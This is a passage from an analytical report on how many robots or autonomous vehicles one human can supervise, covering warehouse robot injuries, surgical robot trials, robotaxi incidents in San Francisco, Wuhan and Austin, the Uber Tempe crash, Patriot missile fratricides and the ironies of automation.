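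Deaths are rare but fit this pattern. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports 41 deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of cases, a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths.

Mobile robots appear more often in recent records of severe injuries than in older ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, which mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mainly broke legs and feet.

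These counts can't show whether mobile robots are safer, because they don't include how many robots were running or how long people spent near them. They may also miss cases. Claims Journal (2019) quotes US government researchers who complained that injury records had no standard code for robots.

A higher supervision ratio could increase the danger to each technician. With 1,000 robots that each need help every 200 hours, a lone technician would enter the robot area five times an hour, or 40 times in an eight-hour shift. Halving the number of technicians would double the entries per person, even if the robots broke down at the same rate. It would also add time pressure, which might lead people to skip safety steps.

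Amazon's technicians used to mark off the area where they would be working so that the software would send robots around it. In 2019, the company described a vest that lets robots detect the wearer from further away and change their routes. The vest removes a step that someone could forget, but makes the technician's safety depend on the vest and the software working.

ISO 3691-4, the main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the trucks to have emergency stop controls and to stop when they detect people in their path. It also sets rules for the site, such as restricting access where there isn't enough room for a person to stay clear of a truck. An American standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for the companies that make the robots and those that install them. Neither standard sets a maximum number of robots per operator.

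US rules also generally require workers to switch off a machine and lock out its power before servicing it. On a robot floor, that protects the technician from the broken robot but not from the others driving past, so each repair requires someone to close that part of the floor or stop the traffic, which interrupts robots that were working normally.

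## Surgical robots: laboratory trials and device approvals

Hospitals still assign at least one surgeon to each surgical robot, a supervision ratio of 1 or lower. The robot works inside a patient, whereas a warehouse robot can usually wait for a technician without harming anyone. The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with it in 2025, according to a figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

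### Who is in the room

During a da Vinci operation, the surgeon controls the robot remotely from a console, usually in the same room as the patient and a few metres away. The surgeon looks at a 3D picture from a camera inside the body and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms, working through small cuts in the skin, copy those movements on a smaller scale.

The robot does little by itself, and it doesn't decide where to cut. It filters out the tremor in the surgeon's hands, keeps each instrument pivoting around the point where it enters the body, and holds its arms still when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer.

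An assistant, who may be another surgeon, stands beside the patient to change instruments, suck away blood and pass in stitches. Normally a nurse also handles the sterile instruments, another nurse fetches supplies, and someone gives the anaesthetic. Including the console surgeon, that makes five people, so the ratio is 1 robot per console surgeon but 0.2 robots per person in the room.

Hospitals buy the da Vinci mainly to make operating through small cuts easier rather than to save staff, so its low ratio of robots to people doesn't mean it has failed.

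### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers rank surgical robots by how much the robots do without the surgeon. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues used a five-level scale to classify robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They screened 37,981 database records from 2015 to December 2023 and found 49 different robots.

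| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a set task that the surgeon starts | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out after the surgeon approves it | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
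| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a human | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 cut bone, guide prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. Only one was new since 2015. Each robot model is counted once, however often hospitals use it, so the da Vinci is a single entry at level 1.

Nobody seems to have published a newer full count. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a later review, gives the same 86% share for level 1. One device approved since then is a camera system that follows an operation by itself. The robotics researcher Axel Krieger described its approval as recent in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025).

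Level numbers from different reviews aren't always comparable. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 1, but another common scale puts it at its lowest level, 0. *Surgery 4.0* rates bone-cutting robots and laser eye surgery at level 4, while Lee and colleagues rate a bone-cutting robot at level 3. A company could therefore appear to have made progress by switching scales.

A higher level of autonomy doesn't raise the supervision ratio either. A surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor while the level 3 bone-cutting robot works, so its ratio is 1, the same as the da Vinci's.

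FDA clearance is also weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. For 44 of the 49 robots, the maker had to show through non-clinical testing that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 19 had accompanying clinical data, though these included all three robots at level 3. Lee and colleagues note speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need the FDA's strictest form of approval.

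### STAR: stitching bowel in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of bowel together. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, tested it on four live pigs. One robot arm held a suturing tool and another held a camera that tracked fluorescent markers on the bowel. The basic procedure had four steps:

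1. The robot waited for a pause in the pig's breathing, scanned the bowel and proposed where to put the stitches.
2. The operator chose or approved a plan.
3. The robot placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
4. The robot scanned the bowel again. If the tissue had moved more than 3 millimetres, it prompted the operator to start a new plan.

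If a stitch missed, the operator shifted the tool slightly and repeated the stitch. In the live pigs, the operator also had to approve firing the needle, for safety.

STAR placed 86 stitches and got 57 (66%) right the first time. The operator had to correct the other 29. A surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand and placed 12 of 21 stitches (57%) without repositioning the needle. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 25.6 minutes.

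All four pigs survived the planned week. The researchers then tested how much pressure each join could withstand, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the limit, but STAR's other two failed at 0.12 and 0.23. Saeidi and colleagues write that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. That is hard to accept when two of STAR's four joins were weak and there was only one pig for comparison.

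STAR did better on artificial bowel than in pigs, placing 83% of stitches correctly the first time. It averaged 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using hand-held instruments. It took 55 minutes, compared with 32 for the da Vinci surgeons. The researchers attributed its lower accuracy in pigs partly to differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue and extra movement, all of which would also occur in human patients.

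### SRT-H: clipping and cutting on pig organs

Three years later, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a robot that completed a longer series of steps without human intervention, but on organs outside the body. The task, one part of removing a gallbladder, took 17 steps. The robot had to find the duct and the artery leading to the gallbladder, put three clips on each, and cut between the clips.

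STAR relied on hand-designed planning software, whereas SRT-H learned by imitating people. The researchers recorded about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders with a research version of the da Vinci. Some demonstrations started from a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

SRT-H has two AI models. The first processes the camera images every three seconds and produces an instruction in words, which can be the next step or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The second turns the instruction into movements.

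The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. It corrected its own mistakes about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. Those corrections matter because errors add up over a long procedure, as the project page for *SRT-H* explains. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could never recover from a failure, it would finish only 84% of procedures.

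People still loaded the clips and swapped the tools while the robot paused. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved more smoothly. Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that someone could step in. The comparison involved only one surgeon, and the instruments had been changed so that they didn't clip or cut.

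Eight successes out of eight also don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of removing eight gallbladders without a failure. In human patients, surgeons seriously injure a bile duct in a few of every thousand gallbladder removals. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's injury rate was below 3 in 1,000, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury.

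The test also left out much of the operation. The robot didn't separate the gallbladder from the liver or take it out. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing, although the researchers did test the robot with red dye that imitated blood. Krieger's team planned to try live pigs next.

### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues have since used live rabbits to test a robot that learned by imitation. Surgeons in Seoul removed the appendix from four rabbits using ordinary instruments with motion sensors attached, rehearsing the cut many times on each animal. The researchers trained the robot's software on 849 of the resulting recordings. Two robot arms then attempted the operation on four other rabbits and completed it on three.

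A surgeon supervised the robot and told it when to move to the next phase, for example from lifting the appendix to cutting it. The software was supposed to recognise the phase from the camera image, but failed to do so with the camera used in the live operations. The robot could cut with electric current only if the operator had enabled it. Yee and colleagues explicitly don't claim full autonomy, and each surgeon still supervised only one robot.

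Robots had less independence in other recent work on live animals. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports two operations in which a humanoid robot removed gallbladders from pigs, with a person controlling its hands throughout. None of the robots in these animal and organ tests appears to have operated autonomously on a person yet.

### What can happen in an unattended minute

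Neglect time is hard to average in surgery because it changes so much during one operation. STAR could safely scan the bowel unwatched for a minute, but a robot cutting next to an artery could do serious harm in a few seconds.

Averaging STAR's supervision time would give a misleading estimate of how many robots one operator could handle. Supervision (approvals and small adjustments) took 10.2 of the 62 minutes, so the fan-out formula gives about six robots per operator. But the operator had to correct a stitch about every nine minutes and, if every stitch needed approval, approve one about every three minutes. The operator also had to watch for missed stitches in between, and someone supervising six of these robots would have overlooked many of them.

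The danger of stopping varies just as much. STAR could pause between stitches with little risk, and SRT-H paused to let people change its tools. But a robot that stops with an artery half cut leaves the patient bleeding. Even a pause at a good moment keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes such a stop during a pig operation in which a veterinarian controlled the robot from a console. The robotic part lasted 32.5 minutes, including 3.7 minutes when the system stalled until someone restarted the software. A patient losing 100 millilitres of blood a minute would lose 370 millilitres during a stall of that length, unless somebody at the table could stop the bleeding by hand.

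A surgical robot can therefore often stop safely only if a skilled person is next to the patient. The chest is especially difficult because the lungs move and large blood vessels are close by. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, these problems will probably delay autonomous robots there.

### Bone, hair and eyes

Robots already do some tasks on patients with much less direct control. Before a knee or hip replacement with the TSolution One, planning software designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The robot then cuts the bone to fit the implant while the surgeon watches. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the treatment and fixes the eye in place, and the lasers follow a programmed sequence.

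These tasks are easier to automate because the robot can measure the target beforehand and it hardly changes shape. Bone is rigid, and a surgeon can clamp it. Bowel stretches and slides whenever the robot touches it, so STAR had to keep scanning.

Errors and interruptions do even less harm in hair transplantation. The ARTAS robot takes out hair follicles one at a time and adjusts when the patient moves. It can stop after any follicle, and a mistake usually ruins only that one. This may be the most promising kind of surgery for testing whether one person can supervise two robots, although nobody seems to have published such a trial.

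### One surgeon, several operations

Some surgeons already oversee two operations at once. In this practice, called overlapping surgery, a senior surgeon does the critical part of one operation while a trainee or colleague opens or closes another patient. The American College of Surgeons considers it inappropriate for the critical parts of the two operations to overlap.

Eric Sun and colleagues compared overlapping operations with others in a 2019 JAMA study of 66,430 operations at eight US medical centres. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no clear overall difference in deaths (1.9% with overlap and 1.6% without) or complications (12.8% and 11.8%). But among high-risk patients, 5.8% died after overlapping operations and 4.7% after others. Overlapping operations also took about half an hour longer.

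Anaesthesia provides evidence on higher ratios. In the United States, one anaesthesiologist may direct up to four operations at once, with a nurse anaesthetist or trainee staying with each patient. Michael Burns and colleagues reported in JAMA Surgery in 2022 that 5.1% of patients died or had a major complication when the anaesthesiologist covered an average of one to two operations. The figure rose to 5.8%, or about 7 more patients in every 1,000, when the average was three to four. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but hospitals didn't assign the ratios at random, so other differences may explain part of the increase.

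Both studies are about supervising trained people. A trainee can notice when something looks wrong, press on a bleeding vessel and call for help. If a robot replaced the trainee, the hospital would need someone else in the room who could do those things, or the senior surgeon would have to stay.

Remote surgery lets the surgeon work from a distance but doesn't increase the number of robots per person. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed a gallbladder from a patient in Strasbourg, with other surgeons beside her in case the connection failed, so the procedure used more surgeons than a normal operation. *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications* describes a smaller test in which 11 surgeons removed a model gallbladder both locally and remotely. An assistant still had to supply and collect the thread.

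Delay is another limit. According to earlier research cited by Liang and colleagues, a delay below 150 milliseconds is preferable for surgical robots. They measured about 156 milliseconds on their humanoid.

Remote surgery could still help a surgeon treat more patients one after another. A surgeon who drives three hours between two hospitals could spend that time operating. A remote surgeon could also switch quickly between patients, but would need to find out what had happened in the second operation before taking over.

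### The shortage of surgeons

Supporters of autonomous surgery often argue that there won't be enough surgeons. *ImitateCholec*, which describes a training dataset for gallbladder surgery, begins with the growing worldwide shortage of surgeons. Krieger told Science Friday that populations are ageing and that each surgeon's caseload will double in ten years. He wants robots to do parts of an operation while the surgeon watches, especially late in the day when the surgeon is tired. He said that a surgeon would always supervise.

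If every robot needs its own surgeon, robots that work more slowly than surgeons make the shortage worse. At STAR's speed in pigs, a surgeon would have to supervise at least 2.4 robots at once to complete as many bowel joins as by hand. At SRT-H's speed, the surgeon would need about 1.4 robots to match the manual rate of clipping and cutting. Neither trial had anyone supervise more than one robot. The robots may get faster, since both teams slowed them down for safety, but a faster robot gives its supervisor less time to notice a mistake.

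Surgeons who mostly watch may also get less practice at operating, which would make them less ready to take over. A robot that does only the surgeon's manual work does not help a hospital that is short of nurses or anaesthetists.

The argument is stronger where the alternative is no operation. A patient in a remote area might reasonably accept a robot that is slower or somewhat less safe than a good surgeon. But that patient's hospital is also less likely to have someone who can take over when the robot stops.

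Robots could reduce staffing sooner by replacing the surgeon's assistant rather than the surgeon. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that held the camera during an operation on a live pig. The surgeon guided the camera to the right area by hand, and the robot then kept the instruments in view. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that held tissue out of the way in simulated operations. The researchers compared it with human assistants of three skill levels, all working with the same lead surgeon.

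If a robot like this replaced a second surgeon at the table, two surgeons could treat two patients at once. Each would still watch only one patient and would quickly notice if the robot pointed the camera the wrong way. The hospital would still need somebody to change instruments and help in an emergency, though that person might not have to be a surgeon.

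## Accident investigations: how supervision fails

People who supervise vehicles remotely often can't see right away that something has gone wrong, as a surgeon standing next to a robot usually can. After an accident, investigators have to work out what the operator saw, what request the vehicle sent and how long the operator took to respond.

Two US agencies do most of the accident investigation for driverless cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. The company writes the recall report explaining the fault, so the report is weaker evidence than an independent finding.

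### San Francisco: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars sometimes wait at a dark light for a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

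The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. A summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives these figures:

- More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders dealt with at least two of those cars themselves.
- At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.
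- In one case, city staff waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond.

The first figure probably counts stalls, not different cars, because Fortune reported that Waymo operated hundreds of robotaxis in the city at the time.

The agents couldn't answer fast enough, and no published account attributes the problem to an agent's mistake. Waymo told the hearing that the same surge had slowed its hotline for first responders, so firefighters and police had trouble getting through.

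Koopman, the vehicle-safety researcher, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo suspended service that evening, but he thought it should have done so as soon as its cars got into difficulty.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the agents' advice. He also suggested that Waymo might have managed the queue badly, which can make delays much longer than a shortage of staff alone would. Waymo later confirmed that there was a queue but didn't say how well it had managed it. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In that situation, answering the oldest request first may achieve nothing, because the car that sent it can't move until another car does.

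Waymo apologised at the hearing. Its main remedy is a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It has also given hotline staff more training and started ranking problems by urgency. But it declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also declined to say how many cars it had per operator, although it had published the two numbers needed to estimate that ratio weeks earlier.

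The software update should shorten the queue by removing human confirmations that Waymo introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. But if a car now misjudges a dark junction, an agent is less likely to be involved in time to correct it.

### Wuhan: a shared system fails

Just before 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan started calling the police to report that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic police officer's count of at least 100 cars. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

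The police blamed a "system failure". ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, attributes the outage more specifically to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. The loss triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, stopping where they were, and several other vehicles then rear-ended them. This would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is a commentator's account, not an official finding. Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April.

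If the connection was down, remote staff could not see through the cars' cameras or send the cars advice. Public accounts do not establish whether it was down completely. One passenger told reporters that the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button, and ifeng reports that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Apollo Go sent staff to the scene, and traffic police rescued passengers.

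Baidu had about three vehicles per operator in 2024, according to press reports. If it still did in 2026, that ratio did little to help these passengers, even though it was one of the lowest known in the industry.

Stopping in the road may also have been the wrong response. Smith has argued for years that the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, and waits there for remote help, arguably shouldn't be called "level 4", a label for cars that can handle their own failures.

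Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In late April, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or expanding to new cities (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

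The suspension appears to be over. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that China was authorising robotaxis again. By 3 August, people could again order an Apollo Go car in parts of Wuhan, according to ifeng.

A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The standard would be mandatory, and companies could not meet it by hiring more operators.

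### Austin: the operator gives the wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

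An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

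The car had done the right thing by stopping and asking, but whatever check it made of the agent's answer didn't catch the mistake.

The NTSB's page doesn't give a reason for the agent's "No" answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, been in a hurry, or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The page also leaves out how long the answer took and how many other requests the agent had just handled, so it's unclear whether workload contributed. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months.

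Most of what regulators have published about Waymo and school buses concerns a different fault, which did not involve an agent's answer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release from August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo finished updating 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025 and knew of 12 related citations.

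Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, and said Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that there had been no collisions and that the cars were better than human drivers around school buses.

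In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the 2025 recall had worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that cites the agency's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Through the query, which isn't a finding of fault, NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents. The January case suggests one cause that changing the driving software might not remove.

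### Closed freeway lanes: the car may not know it needs help

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

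Elliot Slade, a passenger in one car that May, described construction signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up. He recalled telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. It also gave remote agents more ability to help a car that enters one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

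On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that these incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after the company's corrective measures.

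Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which returns the supervision ratio there to one car per person.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. As of late November it had no software remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways. The ban will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work.

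Waymo filed another recall the same day for a different problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The second recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic and something briefly hid the officer from the car.

Neither the June recall report nor the DMV's statement, as CBS News reports it, mentions whether any of the cars on the freeway requested help. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has no reason to request help with it. A car that recognises the zone but gives priority to another hazard might request help, but at 60 mph it would cover about 134 metres in five seconds, so it might be well inside the zone before an agent replied. The extra remote help that Waymo added in June suggests that agents could previously do too little for these cars, but it doesn't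 prove that the cars never requested help.

### Tempe: the watcher looks away

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer avoid her. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

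Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

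Months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one. A second person sitting beside Vasquez would have had a good chance of noticing the phone, but might not have saved Herzberg, because that person's main job had been to record what the software did.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it started again, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and removed the one-second delay. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

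Vasquez was watching only one car and could see the road through the windscreen, so neither overload nor radio delay can explain the crash. Monitoring a car that usually drives well is monotonous, and in experiments people are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare.

### Patriot missiles: seconds to object

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The battery's operators believed it was aimed at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

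The British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't get a wider picture of the airspace from other units. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

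On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile. In his book *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready but gave no order to fire. The crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired by itself as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriots had faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would have reported about nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. A crew that trusted the system because it was right more than 99.9% of the time would have been wrong about half the times it fired.

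The task force recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better sharing of information between units and more control for the operators. More control is useful only if the crew has other information to compare with the system's classification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had little reason to doubt the system's classification and only about a minute to check it.

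### Which failures more operators would fix

These cases had different causes, so adding staff would have helped in some and hardly at all in others.

| Case | Would more operators have helped? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Yes, up to a point | Fewer requests and an earlier suspension of service |
| Wuhan | Probably not while the cars were offline | Cars that can get out of traffic without a connection |
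| Austin | Only if a second person checked the answer | A rule that keeps the car waiting when in doubt |
| Closed freeway lanes | Not if they only answered requests | An automatic alarm when a car enters a known closure |
| Tempe | Possibly, as a second pair of eyes | Checks on the driver's attention and earlier braking |
| Patriot | Unlikely | Better identification and more time |

In San Francisco, the problem may have been how close together the requests came, rather than the total amount of work. If each of the 1,500 stalls needed five minutes of an agent's time, that would be 125 hours of work, which 70 agents (the number Waymo had on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026) could finish in under two hours. But if all the requests arrived within one hour, Waymo would have needed at least 125 agents for San Francisco alone to clear them in that hour. Keeping that many people on duty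 every day for a rare power cut would be expensive, and taking cars off the road early costs less.

More phone staff might have helped the passengers in Wuhan, even if nobody could reach the cars, because they could have answered the passengers' calls and sent help.

Having a second agent check each school bus encounter in Austin would add little work. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If a second agent spent 30 seconds on each of 5,000 encounters, the checks would take about 42 hours a week, compared with the roughly 11,760 hours a week needed to keep 70 agents on duty around the clock. But the second agent would see the same images and could make the same mistake. It would probably be safer for the car to keep waiting unless both the agent and the car's own sensors indicate that the bus has finished loading. Some cars would then wait unnecessarily, which is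 annoying but much less serious than hitting a child.

The freeway cases are the hardest to solve with staff. If 1,000 cars were on freeways at once and each person could watch ten, Waymo would need 100 people on duty just for that, more than all the agents it had on duty at any time in February. They would be watching for something that happened eleven times in about six weeks, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Software could continuously check every car's position against a list of planned closures, though it would miss unplanned closures and any left off an out-of-date list.

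### Why cases don't give rates

An accident report can show how supervision fails but not how often. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car passing a school bus. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, but it couldn't tell from one video how many.

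Comparing Waymo's safety with that of human drivers requires knowing how often each encountered stopped school buses. Peña said human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Waymo's two dozen in roughly half a school year would be about 48 in a full one, or around a 200th of the human total. Waymo's cars therefore did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about 1 in 200 of all encounters with stopped buses.

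Similarly, we can't tell much about the agents' accuracy from one wrong answer. If agents answered 10,000 questions a day and got 99.99% of them right, they would still give one wrong answer every day.

A collection of accidents will make remote operators look less useful than they are, because their successes mostly go unreported. There is no investigation or news story when an agent correctly tells a car to wait or quickly confirms that it can cross a dark junction. When a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later had the car move to the kerb. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that help only because there had been a crash.

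Accident investigations can also miss failures of supervision, because some don't lead to an accident. If an agent approves a risky manoeuvre and nothing happens, the company may never find out that the approval was wrong. Regulators could learn more by checking a random sample of ordinary requests, including those that ended well.

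## Arguments for and against removing the human

After an accident in which a supervisor looked away or gave a wrong answer, a company could stop asking people to approve each action but still employ someone who can suspend the whole fleet. Many arguments for ending these approvals don't justify dismissing that person.

### The jobs automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervisors fail. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

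Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator normally brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, but after a long period of only watching may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. Takeovers also demand more skill than normal operation because they usually happen when something has gone wrong.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the system. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A remote assistant who opens a request from an unfamiliar car may have a few seconds to understand its situation.

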